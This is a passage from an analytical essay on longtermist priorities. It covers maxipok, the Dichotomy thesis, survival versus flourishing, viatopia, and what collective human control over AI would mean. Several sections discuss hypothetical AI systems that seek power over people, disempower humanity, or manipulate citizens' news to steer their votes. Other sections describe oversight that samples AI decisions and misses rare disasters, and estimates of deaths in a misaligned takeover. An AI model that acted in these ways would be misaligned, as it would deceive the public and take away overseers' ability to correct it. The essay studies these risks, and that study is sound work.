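But the ceiling has to fall within a narrow range. It must be low enough for most surviving futures to come near it, and well above the value the world has already achieved. If it were only slightly above that value, little would be left to gain, and the far future would lose its overriding importance.

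Aliens complicate matters further. Let W be the total well-being in the universe, and suppose its value is

W / (W + 1)

If humans are alone, a future with 9 units of well-being achieves 90 percent of the maximum value and one with 90 units achieves 99 percent, so the larger future is only slightly better. But if aliens already account for a million units, the larger human future adds almost exactly ten times as much value as the smaller one, because the curve relating well-being to value is practically straight over the short stretch that humans can affect.

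This result depends on how quickly the curve levels off. The hyperbolic tangent, MacAskill and Assadi's example of a function with a ceiling, levels off much faster, so the larger future would add hardly more than the smaller one, however many aliens there were. Their stronger objection is that if suffering has no corresponding limit, futures can range from slightly bad to almost unimaginably bad instead of falling into two clusters.

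### Best uses that dwarf all others

The remaining argument for Dichotomy is that the best way of using matter and energy may be so much better than the others that only a future devoted to it is worth much. This argument doesn't depend on convergence or a ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi call the hypothetical best product "valorium". If pleasure is the only good, valorium would be whatever kind of computer produces the most pleasure per joule.

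The test of this idea excludes harmful uses of resources and uses that are nearly as good as the best. The claim is that the likely uses that remain produce, on average, less than a thousandth of the value of the very best ones. The fact that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless doesn't establish this, since nearly all arrangements of metal fail to make a car and yet General Motors still produces cars.

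Some people report experiences far better than the rest of their lives. Dostoevsky wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt during epileptic seizures. In one survey, over half of the respondents called their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But psychologists have found that sensations such as brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the light or sound that causes them, and pleasant feelings may follow a similar law. Both findings could be right. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but either could be vastly better than eating ice cream.

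People can test their intuitions by choosing between two versions of the next ten years. In one, every moment is as good as the best they have ever known. In the other, they get three days of the best experience physically possible, and the rest is no better or worse than being unconscious. Three days are about 1/1,200 of ten years, so anyone who prefers the first version implies that the best possible experience is less than 1,200 times as good as the best human one so far. MacAskill and Assadi find the first version at least as attractive as the second, though they add that everyone may lack imagination.

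Human experience may also be a poor guide to how intense joy can be. In one minute, a predator can end an animal's chances of having offspring, but nothing good that happens in a minute improves those chances nearly as much. Evolution would therefore have favored making pain stronger than joy. A mind with a different history might feel joys as intense as the worst human pain. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this argument.

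If this argument for Dichotomy succeeded, trillions of free and contented people living ordinary lives would belong to the nearly worthless cluster because they hadn't made valorium. Maxipok's logic would hold, but an OK outcome would be extremely rare. Survival would look almost irrelevant unless something else went right, whereas convergence and a low ceiling support Dichotomy in a way that makes survival look nearly sufficient.

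### Divided resources

Different groups may share the future, and MacAskill and Assadi think this more general problem undermines all three arguments. If one group controls 30 percent of the galaxies and uses them as well as possible, while the others produce almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30 percent of the maximum. The group's share could just as well be 3 or 70 percent. Individuals may also split what they own between their own pleasures and a good cause. Helping people with better values get a slightly larger share would then improve the future, even if it prevented no catastrophe.

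One reader objected that division could make futures more alike. Suppose 10,000 groups settle space, and each has a separate 20 percent chance of using its resources well. In almost every surviving future, the share that does so will be within one percentage point of 20 percent, so surviving futures would form a tight cluster. But the groups would all come from Earth and share much of its history. A change in Earth's culture or laws before they left could raise all their chances from 20 to 25 percent and move the whole cluster, which Dichotomy says is impossible.

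### Acting without knowing whether Dichotomy is true

Nobody can be sure about convergence, ceilings or valorium, and maxipok needs more confidence than the evidence provides. Let d be the probability that the world government would do no lasting harm because Dichotomy is true. If Dichotomy is false, the government makes the future 5 percent worse. The expected gain from creating it is

0.01 − 0.05(1 − d)

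which is positive only if d is above 80 percent. Someone who thinks Dichotomy is 70 percent likely should therefore still oppose the government.

The calculation assumes that the best futures are equally valuable whether or not Dichotomy is true. If they are far more valuable when it is true, even a small probability of Dichotomy might settle the question. The valorium argument naturally leads to this reply. Suppose stubbing a toe is equally bad on two theories, but on one the best use of a galaxy is a thousand times better than an ordinary use. Much more will seem to be at stake if that theory is true.

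MacAskill and Assadi answer that this reasoning also applies to multiples above a thousand. Suppose someone gives a 90 percent chance to the view that the best uses are 10 times as good as ordinary ones, 9 percent to 1,000 times, 0.9 percent to 100,000 times, and so on. These views contribute 9, 90 and 900 to the expected value, and the contributions keep growing, so the least plausible view on the list would always matter most. They take this as a sign that comparing the theories this way is a mistake, though philosophers haven't agreed on an alternative.

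### Whether only catastrophes last

Maxipok could still hold even if Dichotomy is false, provided that nothing except a catastrophe has permanent effects. Wars, dictators and constitutions might all stop mattering after enough time, as most ancient battles seem to have done. MacAskill and Assadi call this view persistence skepticism.

The case for the world government depends heavily on how long its harm lasts. Suppose the future lasts a billion years, and the government removes a 1 percent risk of extinction but makes life 5 percent worse for part of that time. Removing the risk saves the equivalent of 10 million years, so the government does more harm than good only if the damage lasts for more than 200 million years. An authoritarian regime that fell after ten thousand years would do little harm compared with that benefit.

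But persistence skepticism doesn't support maxipok. If everything short of the end of civilisation fades, permanent dictatorships and flawed realisations fade too, and there is no reason to treat them as existential catastrophes. It implies a different rule, which is to maximise the chance that a civilisation started by humans survives. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this rule would give people no reason to work on AI alignment, because an AI that killed everyone would carry on such a civilisation. The rule wouldn't support the minimal success standard either, since neither human survival nor human control would matter in the long run.

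They reject persistence skepticism because they think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Lock-in could come from an AGI that enforces a constitution indefinitely, or from space settlement. A group that holds a star system may be able to defend it against a much richer attacker, who has to hit precise targets from light years away. The defender could surround itself with protective dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants. If so, each group might keep what it reached first for as long as the stars last.

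The argument about space assumes that the settlers' values don't change. A group could hold its territory for a million years while its descendants forgot why their ancestors wanted it. One reader raised a similar doubt about AI, which might keep the same written goals while new evidence changed what the words in them meant. An AI told to protect "persons" could end up protecting something its makers would never have recognised as a person. Still, maxipok depends on persistence failing almost everywhere, and a single durable institution would be enough to give today's choices a lasting effect.

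### Counting more lock-ins as catastrophes

Cotton-Barratt thinks MacAskill and Assadi argue against an implausibly strong version of Dichotomy, one he doubts Bostrom would have accepted in 2013 (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, EA Forum). In his own version, most things that could be locked in with predictable long-term effects, and that move civilisation away from the best outcomes, leave it less than 10 percent as good as it would otherwise have been. A loss that large already counts as an existential catastrophe.

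If Cotton-Barratt is right, maxipok misses much less than its critics suggest. Suppose ten kinds of lock-in are possible, all equally likely and equally preventable. Nine would each destroy 95 percent of the future's value, and one would destroy 5 percent. Someone who follows maxipok and ignores the mild one overlooks less than 1 percent of what is at stake. Cotton-Barratt concedes that the word "most" matters in his claim, because two civilisations might split the universe evenly and only one might use its half well.

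Cotton-Barratt also objects to the way MacAskill and Assadi restate maxipok. In their version, any action that is close to the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk, at least when the stakes for the long-term future are highest. One good counterexample would refute this claim, whereas a rule of thumb only has to work better than the alternatives people would actually use. He wants practical guidance for finding something better before he discards maxipok.

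As an alternative to maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi propose working on "grand challenges", meaning events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. Examples are the legal rights of digital minds, the division of resources in space, and the design of the first world government. They would also delay some irreversible choices, for instance with a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, or with treaties that lapse unless governments renew them. This is a useful list of topics, but it is harder to follow as a rule of thumb than maxipok because somebody has to estimate whether an event meets the 0.1 percent threshold.

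Cotton-Barratt's defence makes maxipok more plausible by broadening it. If most bad lock-ins are catastrophes, someone following the rule has to worry about the rights of digital minds and the ownership of galaxies, just as MacAskill and Assadi do. Keeping humans alive and in charge would be only part of what the rule requires.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, uses a simple model to compare the goals of surviving and flourishing. "Surviving" is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe that leaves the future nearly worthless. "Flourishing" is the value of the future if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is roughly the product of the two.

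He illustrates this by assuming an 80 percent chance of survival and surviving futures worth 10 percent as much as the best feasible future, which are both close to his own views. Ending all existential risk this century would add 20 percent × 10 percent, or 2 percent of the best feasible future's value. Making every surviving future perfect would add 80 percent × 90 percent, or 72 percent, which is 36 times as much. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10 to 12.5 percent would add as much value as ending the risk.

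The table adds the other estimates from Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) and a last row for someone much more pessimistic about AI.

| Chance of surviving | Value if humanity survives | Gain from ending all the risk | Gain from making survival perfect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
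| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |
| 5% | 10% | 9.5% | 4.5% | 0.5 |

The ratio is above 1 whenever the chance of surviving is higher than the value of survival. If the value of survival is 10 percent, the ratio stays above 1 until existential risk reaches 90 percent. Someone who agrees with MIRI that extinction is more than 90 percent likely unless governments act can accept MacAskill's whole model and still put survival first.

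The answer depends heavily on what counts as surviving. Forethought treats a future as nearly worthless only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where the best feasible future is 100. It would therefore count a dictatorship that permanently cut the future to 5 percent of its potential as survival with poor flourishing, while Cotton-Barratt would count it as an existential catastrophe. Some of the apparent disagreement about priorities comes from this difference in definitions.

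An average of 10 percent also doesn't show how value is distributed across surviving futures. Each might be worth about 10 percent of the best, or one in ten might be nearly perfect and the rest nearly worthless, which is the pattern Dichotomy describes. If the nearly worthless futures fell below Cotton-Barratt's line, existential risk in MacAskill's example would be 92 percent instead of 20, and most work on flourishing would also be work on existential risk. The model can show that survival alone isn't enough, but not whether maxipok or its critics are right.

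Forethought also argues that saving the world is worth less than it first seems, because a world that needs saving is probably badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and a flourishing value of 19 percent, or badly run, with a 38 percent risk and a value of 1 percent. The average risk is again 20 percent and the average value 10 percent. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 percent chance that the world was badly run. The future they saved is therefore worth only 1.9 percent on average, about a fifth of the original 10 percent.

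Forethought also guesses that flourishing gets 10 to 100 times less attention than survival, because most people don't want to die but few worry about subtle moral mistakes in the year 5000. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill adds that existential risk can be high only if people are making a major error, since they have strong selfish reasons to reduce it. A commenter replied that major errors are normal. People spend more on their local sports team, for example, than on research into ageing, which kills nearly everyone who doesn't die of something else first. People's desire to survive is therefore weak evidence that they will pay for it.

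The harder problem for MacAskill is whether anyone knows how to improve flourishing. Forethought guesses that such work is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival, and says this is where the case is most likely to fail. A laboratory can study alignment by itself, but rules about digital minds or distant galaxies need agreement between many governments, and some would require living people to give something up. The work may also take years to have an effect, and superintelligence could already exist by then. Forethought estimates that the difference in scale is roughly 100-fold. Taken literally, its guesses about neglect and tractability cancel out, which leaves flourishing about 100 times as important as survival. But the guesses are rough, and Forethought concludes only that flourishing belongs "at least in the same ballpark".

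Attempts to improve the future can also backfire more easily than attempts to prevent extinction. For example, giving digital minds the vote might protect them from abuse, but they could soon outnumber humans and take control. Another commenter in the same discussion considered preventing extinction one of the most reliable things anyone could do. But how to prevent it isn't always clear. A reader of *Against Maxipok* pointed out that people who fear AI disagree about whether to stop it or to keep developing it and solve alignment before someone more reckless builds advanced AI.

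MacAskill answers the worry about tractability by pointing to the history of work on AI takeover. Ten years earlier, people who wanted to reduce that risk had hardly anywhere to work, and he doubted they could achieve much. Now dozens of organisations are working on it. This shows that a field can grow from almost nothing, though another commenter reasonably asked whether the work had made anyone safer.

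Urgency is another argument for putting survival first. A reader of Forethought's newsletter argued that if existential risk is especially high in the next few years, people should deal with it first and leave flourishing until later. The reply was that waiting makes sense only if other people will work on flourishing later, and that the argument for waiting is generally overstated. Both points seem right, but they apply to different tasks. Decisions about distant galaxies can probably wait for better advice, but the decision about who controls the first superintelligence can't, and it affects both survival and flourishing.

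### Viatopia as a bar in between

If survival is too modest a goal and nobody knows what the best future looks like, society can aim for an intermediate stage. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) proposes "viatopia" (roughly, "by way of this place"), a stage at which society is already heading for a near-best future without having to know in advance what it will be. A teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life can still see that a good education will help, and a civilisation might likewise recognise a good position before choosing a destination.

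MacAskill, who wrote the essay, contrasts this with designing a utopia, which has a bad record. The perfect societies that Plato and his successors described look rather like dystopias today. He also contrasts it with fixing the most urgent problems one at a time, which the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. That may not be enough if superintelligence brings many enormous problems at once. People would have to decide, for instance, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser and safer, and they couldn't make that choice just by listing urgent problems.

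A viatopia might have great wealth, advanced science, a very low risk of catastrophe, and enough coordination to avoid wars. MacAskill compares these to Rawls's primary goods, which are useful to people whatever else they want. It would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reconsider their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments tend to win. Ord's long reflection is one version of viatopia. Viatopia requires more than existential security, because a civilisation could be very safe and still have no interest in asking whether it could do better.

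Viatopia requires a modest form of the convergence that MacAskill and Assadi doubt. A society that can steer towards a near-best future must also want to, even as it grows rich enough to ignore every argument. MacAskill expects less than Bostrom did, since he claims only that people could build such a society, not that surviving societies generally become one. But his provisional list includes both keeping options open and having enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements. These aims conflict, because people lose an option whenever they can't overturn an arrangement.

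It would also be harder to agree on. One critic of the move away from maxipok observed that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, yet would struggle to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on how to decide. Governments can easily share the goals of low risk and avoiding war, but one that fears free debate at home is unlikely to sign a treaty that protects it everywhere.

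The two sides' goals are closer than they appear from their arguments. In his 2013 reply to Beckstead, Bostrom suggested that people might agree to work towards a civilisation that could be trusted to settle moral uncertainty well where possible, and otherwise to find widely acceptable compromises.

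## Whether collective human control is a well-defined goal

Bostrom suggests that people might build a civilisation able to settle moral questions well. His suggestion and the third bar both assume that somebody can steer civilisation. But eight billion people almost never decide anything together, so it isn't obvious what control they would be keeping.

### Three ways to lose power

Bales begins by distinguishing two kinds of power. Power over somebody is the ability to get them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. Power to do things is the capacity to act in a wide range of ways, with or without other people. A hermit with good tools and a fertile valley has plenty of power to do things but no power over anyone.

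Having power over people doesn't always take something from them. A basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays in which position, but they agreed to this and it helps their careers. Bales uses "domination" only for illegitimate power over others. He leaves open what makes power illegitimate, though one plausible factor is whether its holder can ignore the interests of the people under it. Some philosophers think that having such power is enough for domination, even if nobody ever uses it. By that test, AI systems that ran the armies and the banks and answered to nobody would already dominate people, however kindly they behaved. Bales thinks the harder question is whether AI systems would use such power, so he concentrates on that.

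"Incapacitation" is losing the power to build a good life, for example because people can no longer get food and shelter or form friendships. "Disenfranchisement" means that humans as a species lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, and AI systems play the main part in those decisions instead.

People can suffer one of these losses without the others. A peasant under a human tyrant may be hungry and afraid, but humanity has kept its influence by Bales's definition, because he counts even "the dictatorial whims of a single human" as human influence. Under a generous AI, people might have comfortable lives, with friends and interesting hobbies, but no influence over where civilisation was going.

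Bales also describes a case in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way. The AI systems might leave the Earth alone because they care a little about people, or because people have weapons that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Humanity would have no say in almost all of what civilisation did. Bales calls this disenfranchisement, but he doesn't settle whether it is disempowerment, because he finds that question hard to separate from whether the situation is bad. After all, people today don't control any other star systems, so they would lose an opportunity rather than something they already had.

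### Whether AI's gain is humanity's loss

Bales shows that "power" has two meanings, power over others and power to do things, in the argument that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it and one party's gain is always another's loss. If one person gains illegitimate power over another, the other person does lose by it. But a researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do many new things, while her patients also become able to do more. AI systems are usually expected to seek power because money, energy and computers help with almost any goal. These resources give them power to do things, and humans needn't lose anything just because AI systems gain that kind of power.

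The argument therefore also needs a reason for AI systems to want power over people. They might want to use people's labour, or to stop people from switching them off or building a rival. Bales points out that these motives apply only within a certain range of ability. Systems below that range can't control people, and systems above it have little use for human workers and little to fear from human anger. He calls this range the Goldilocks zone and isn't sure it exists. Even within it, AI systems might do better by trading with people, since they would lose a lot in a war and humans would have their own AI systems to help them fight.

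AI systems could also harm people without controlling them, by taking the land, energy and materials that people need. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz's observation that somebody who plants trees or poisons a forest decides what later generations can do there. This kind of harm does not require a Goldilocks zone, because people can lose their farmland to a builder who neither needs nor fears them.

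How much people would lose depends largely on the AI systems' goals. A system whose only goal is to give good advice on one share trade within the next minute needs very few resources. A system that aims to make as much money as possible, with no end date, can always use more and might treat even slight human interference as a threat. Many systems with modest goals could together strip people of resources too, but Bales leaves that possibility aside.

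Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment require extremely strong AI empowerment. The case for expecting them is fairly good if AI systems become far more capable than humans and pursue power without limit for goals that humans can't control. Yudkowsky and Bostrom make roughly these assumptions, and Bales accepts that human disempowerment would be likely if they were true. But he considers the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative, and the case is notably weaker if the assumptions are dropped. This conclusion concerns AI systems that seize power, so it doesn't show that people are safe from gradual disempowerment.

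### Who counts as humanity

If one human ruler is enough for humanity to keep its influence, the third bar protects almost nobody, and the ruler might not even have to stay alive. Assadi says in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that humanity would count as having chosen its future if some group of humans once decided what goals to give the AI systems that run society. A dictator who gave his machines permanent orders and then died would meet this condition, although nobody living could change anything. Bales adds in a note that humans could, in a sense, direct civilisation even after their own extinction if AI systems carried out a plan that humans had left behind.

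One could instead ask how many people would have to act together to change civilisation's course. Under a dictator the answer is one, and nobody else's wishes matter. If every change needed the consent of everyone on Earth, the answer would be eight billion, and any one person could block a change. Most people who want humanity to stay in control presumably mean something between these extremes. But no number is obviously right, and a majority of the world's population could still oppress the rest.

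"Humanity" could also mean the people alive today or each generation in turn. In the forum discussion *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, one participant realised that he had been thinking only of present-day humans. The two meanings can require opposite policies. People alive today can control the long-term future only by stopping their descendants from changing course, but giving each generation control means leaving those descendants free, even to build a world that people today would hate.

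### Whether a group can have a will

Even if everybody agreed that humanity means all living adults, with one vote each, humanity might not have a consistent view about what to do. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) explains why with the example of a court. Three judges agree that a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. Two judges think there was a valid contract, and two think he broke it if there was one, but only one judge believes both. A majority therefore accepts each condition for liability, but a majority also finds him not liable. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

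The same thing could happen with a ban on superintelligence. Suppose humanity consists of three equally large blocs that all agree governments should ban superintelligence only if it could kill everyone and the ban would be enforceable.

| | Could it kill everyone? | Could governments enforce a ban? | Should they ban it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc B | No | Yes | No |
| Bloc C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
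| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each bloc is consistent, but the majority view isn't. There will be a ban if people vote on the danger and on enforcement and then do what the results imply, but not if they vote on the ban itself.

List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can all afford it. Two of the three say yes to each question, but each employee says no to a different one. All three therefore oppose the sacrifice, even though a majority accepts each reason for it. An AI administrator that adopted the majority's belief on each question and acted on the result could impose a policy that everyone opposed.

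No voting system removes the problem completely. List and Pettit prove that no procedure meeting three conditions can always turn consistent individual views into a group view that is consistent, answers every question, and includes whatever follows from its other answers. The conditions are that the procedure must work for every possible combination of consistent individual views, give everyone's views the same weight, and decide every question in the same way, looking only at people's answers to that question.

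Groups do make decisions, so they must be giving up at least one of these requirements. They can do so in several ways:

- People can discuss the questions until their views are more alike. Majority voting is then safe if an odd number of voters could stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side. The person in the middle agrees with the majority every time, and her views are consistent. The three blocs can't line up like this. Bloc C shares one belief with A and the other with B, so it has to stand between them, but then the only supporters of a ban are in the middle.
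- They can give one person or a small board the power to decide, perhaps only when the votes conflict. This gives up equality.
- They can vote on the reasons first and accept whatever follows. They then have to agree on which questions are the reasons, and they may have to adopt a policy that most of them oppose.
- They can adopt a view only if a very large majority shares it. With *k* connected questions, the group's views are always consistent if each one needs the support of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the people.

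The rule about very large majorities works because, if more than nine-tenths of the voters support each of ten views, fewer than a tenth reject each one. Even if nobody rejects more than one view, the dissenters can't include everybody. At least one person must therefore hold all ten views, and if that person is consistent, so are the views. The drawback is that the group will often have no view at all. In the example of the ban there are three questions, so a view needs the support of more than two-thirds. Exactly two-thirds of humanity is on the winning side each time, so humanity would have no view on the danger, on enforcement or on the ban.

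This problem doesn't rule out a group having a will. Courts and companies face it too, and they manage to act because their members accepted a procedure beforehand. Humanity has no such procedure, and whoever chose one could sometimes choose the outcome too. An AI that organised the voting on the ban could get either result by deciding which questions to ask, even if it reported every vote honestly. So if collective control means carrying out humanity's will, somebody first has to build an institution that gives humanity one, and people would have to trust whoever designed it.

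### Whether there was any control to lose

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *No One Rules The World* that people usually don't understand the consequences of what they do, and coordinate badly even when they do. Each person or organisation pursues its own local ends, and most people may dislike the combined result. New technology has mostly appeared when somebody wanted it enough, whatever the rest of the world thought, and in Hanson's words, "no one has been driving the tech train." If Hanson is right, humanity has never controlled its future, so it can't lose that control to AI.

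Humanity didn't collectively choose to take up farming. As Assadi explains, land could feed more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so when farmers' growing populations led to fights over land, the farmers tended to win. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases, so most people probably wouldn't have chosen this. But nobody in the Stone Age could organise a worldwide vote, and a band that refused to farm would probably have lost its land.

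Hanson's argument is less convincing for the recent past. *The choice transition* notes that people decided to put humans on the Moon and to eradicate smallpox, and then did both. It also says that today's world, with its nuclear weapons and climate change, isn't close to what people in the 1870s probably hoped for their great-great-grandchildren. It concludes that the obstacles to steering history are now a matter of degree. People can choose some large outcomes and may become better at choosing others.

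Hanson's opponents therefore have to say what they are comparing an AI future with. The forum post *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI* suggests three clearer worries. Even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives and surroundings, future people might be unusually unhappy with their world, or humanity might miss a rare chance to take control of its future for the first time. The post points out that all three could happen even if AI systems did roughly what their users wanted. Similarly, the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons failed mainly because of politics rather than flaws in the weapons' design.

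The post also makes a useful comparison with *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in a simulated world. Those people may have almost as much control over the long-run future as hunter-gatherers did 20,000 years ago, but they have far less control over their own lives. Much of the fear of losing control of the future may be fear of losing control over everyday life.

One participant replied to the post that AI threatens humanity's potential to control its future, which humanity can lose even if it has never used it. Another went further, arguing that AI will take control of the future one way or another, so deciding how that happens is humanity's first and last chance to have a say in the future.

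This rescues the idea of losing control, but it makes the third bar much harder to pass. Assadi thinks humanity might gain the ability to choose through a world government, very strong cooperation between states, or defences so good that nobody has to compete. Suppose each has a 30 percent chance of happening if the others don't. The chance that none of them happens is then 0.7³, or about 34 percent. For that to fall below 5 percent, each would need a chance of about 63 percent. If humanity needs at least one of the three to choose its future, then at 30 percent each it has at least a 34 percent chance of never choosing it, even if no AI disobeys anybody. Someone who defines control as realised potential would have to count those futures as failures.

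Hanson's wider challenge is about values. He suggests in *AI fear is mostly fear of future* that chatbots frighten people because they make it easier to believe in a future where AI fills many important roles. Human values have also changed a great deal without AI, mainly through competition, chance and new technology rather than deliberation, according to Hanson. One participant in the forum discussion replied that human biology strongly favours certain values, whereas AI systems needn't have the same biases, which is a good reason to worry more about the values of AI than about those of future humans.

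Carlsmith thinks Hanson may exaggerate how much modern values would horrify the ancient Greeks if they had time to reflect, but he takes the challenge seriously. If human values would drift until the future seemed worthless to people today, those who want a good future have a reason to control their descendants more, not to worry less about AI. Carlsmith finds this uncomfortable, as would most people who think each generation should decide for itself.

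### Wants that AI has shaped, and decisions it makes

People can also seem to be in control when they aren't. Bales cites the political theorist Steven Lukes, who argued that one can exercise power over people by shaping what they want and believe, so that they willingly do what suits somebody else. Bales doesn't count this as disenfranchisement, but he thinks it raises similar issues.

Suppose an AI chooses most of the news that people in a city see, and it wants a new dam. The citizens vote for the dam, which wouldn't have been built without their vote. But if the AI hadn't wanted the dam, they would have voted against it. The AI therefore controls how the citizens vote, even though their vote controls whether the dam is built. Counting the votes wouldn't reveal the AI's control, because the votes are genuine.

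Parents, teachers and advertisers influence what people want all the time, so human control can't require that nobody has influenced them. A better test is whether the influence would still work if people understood it. A teacher can explain how she convinced her pupils that smoking is dangerous, and they will go on believing it. If voters learned that an AI had won them over by imitating the voices of people they loved, many would probably change their minds.

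An AI might pass this test by teaching people to approve of its methods. Asking them afterwards whether they are happy with the result doesn't help, because, as Carlsmith points out, almost anyone is glad that the process that created them didn't give them different values. Even beings that wanted to maximise suffering would be glad of this. Asking people before the influence begins, when they can still object, is more informative.

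People who know what they want can delegate the work to AI without losing control, just as a taxi passenger chooses the destination and can ask the driver to stop. But they may lose control if they delegate more than they can supervise, as the passenger would if she had to oversee ten thousand taxis at once.

Suppose an AI administration makes 10,000 important decisions a year and a parliament has time to study 200 of them, picked at random. If 5 percent of the decisions are bad, the parliament will find about ten bad ones and learn that something is wrong. But if one decision is disastrous, the parliament has a 2 percent chance of studying it. The parliament could ask other AI systems to search for disasters, but then it would have to trust those systems. People who delegate nearly everything can control the general quality of the work more easily than they can prevent a single terrible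 mistake.

### Three definitions and three cases

"Humanity is in control" could mean at least three things. It could mean that humans influence the decisions that shape civilisation, which is close to Bales's idea. It could mean that humans can reverse those decisions. Or it could mean that civilisation turns out as humans would want if they had thought carefully about it.

The table applies these definitions to a human dictator with obedient AI systems, a market economy that nobody steers, and an AI administration that most people trust.

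| | Humans have influence | Humans can reverse decisions | Outcomes match what humans would want on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | Yes, because the dictator is human | The dictator can, others can't | Only if he happens to want the same things |
| Unsteered market | Yes, but nobody chooses the direction | Only if enough governments act together | Partly, and partly by luck |
| Trusted AI administration | Very little, if the AI makes the important decisions | Yes, as long as people can dismiss it and cope afterwards | Yes, if it understands people well |

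Influence is the easiest of the three to observe, but it gives the strangest results. A cruel dictatorship counts as human control, while a popular AI administration may not, even if the public can dismiss it at any time. Requiring that influence be widely shared would exclude the dictatorship, but influence is also widely shared in a market, and people there may still end up with an outcome nobody wanted. The same may be true of the spread of farming, which every early farmer influenced a little.

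Assadi distinguishes markets that people control from those they don't by whether somebody set up the competition deliberately and for a purpose. If somebody did, businesses could compete for customers in a future that humanity had chosen. A government that auctions radio frequencies has chosen to use competition. Two countries that abandon safety rules because each fears falling behind haven't chosen it in the same sense, even if both are following their own laws.

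For people who care mainly about results, the most attractive definition of human control is that outcomes match what humans would want on reflection. It allows for changes in values that people would welcome if they understood them. Carlsmith discusses the old idea that Aristotle, who defended slavery, could have come to see that it was wrong. If so, the abolition of slavery is what Aristotle would have wanted on reflection, but he had been dead for more than two thousand years when it happened and had no control over it. An outcome can match people's considered wishes even if they did nothing to bring it about and could have done nothing to prevent it. This definition therefore describes a good result rather than control, and an all-powerful AI with good judgement would easily satisfy it.

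It also assumes that people would agree after reflection. If a monk and a racing driver thought carefully for a century, they might still want different worlds. Somebody would then have to combine their wishes, and the discursive dilemma could recur, because careful thought makes each person's views consistent but not necessarily the group's.

The ability to reverse decisions seems the best of the three. It lets people delegate a great deal and doesn't require anyone to have planned the whole of history. It also fits the most practical reason for wanting control, which is to correct mistakes. But the definition must also require that more than a small group can reverse a decision, or a dictatorship would count as collective control. Those people must also be able to find out what the decision was and act before it's too late.

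A legal right to dismiss an AI administration isn't enough to give the public control over it. If nobody else knows how to run the hospitals and the electricity grid, dismissing the administration could kill more people than keeping it. The public would then lose its power to reverse decisions as the last people with the necessary skills retired over a few decades, even though the constitution hadn't changed. Keeping several independent AI systems and some trained people would preserve more of that power.

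Not every decision should be reversible either. Nobody would say that humanity lost control when it eradicated smallpox, although the people who did it hoped it would be permanent. Someone who has a child makes an irreversible decision without losing control of her life. People can reasonably make some permanent choices, as long as they make them knowingly and keep enough freedom to deal with the consequences. How many are too many is a matter of judgement.

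### Aiming at a vague goal

A defender of the third bar can reply that a goal doesn't need a precise boundary to be useful. Nobody knows exactly how much sleep a person needs, but two hours a night is clearly too little. Likewise, if AI systems have locked everybody in an enclosure and ignore what they say, humans have lost control by any sensible definition. People can work to prevent that without settling who "humanity" is or what it would want after a century of thought.

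This reply is right about sudden takeovers, the cases that worry Yudkowsky most. It also helps with some ordinary choices. If two AI systems are equally useful but the public can inspect and replace only one, choosing that one leaves people with more control under almost any definition.

The reply is weaker if people lose control slowly. Suppose humans make all the important decisions today, and each year AI takes over 2 percent of those that remain. Humans would make about 82 percent of important decisions after ten years, 36 percent after fifty, and 13 percent after a hundred. No single year would stand out as the one when humanity lost control, so there might never be an obvious moment to object.

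People deal with this kind of vagueness elsewhere by drawing a line that is somewhat arbitrary but easy to check. People mature gradually, for example, but a country can set a voting age of 18. Governments could similarly require that humans approve any use of nuclear weapons, or that no AI system take charge of an essential service unless a replacement is ready. Such rules would leave many cases undecided, but they would give people something definite to defend well before control was in doubt.

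A vague goal of human control is least useful when one kind of control comes at the expense of another. A world government might let humanity choose its direction for the first time, but each person would have less power to escape or resist that government. Many independent states would give people more places to go, but competition might carry all of them towards a future that nobody wants. Supporters of either arrangement can say it keeps humanity in control. They disagree about how much freedom to give up for a say in where civilisation goes, and a clearer definition of "control" wouldn't settle that.

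## Whether survival without human control counts as failure

If AI systems seized all power, humans would have lost control by almost any definition, but some or all humans might still be alive. This outcome is a failure under the minimal success standard, which requires both survival and control. Someone who cares mainly about how well people live may disagree that it is a failure.

### Whether people would survive a takeover

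Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would, on average, kill about half of the people alive at the time, with about a 25 percent chance of killing everyone. He defines a takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power by means other than deals with humans that they mostly honour. He counts people as dead if an AI turns them into somebody very different without their informed consent.

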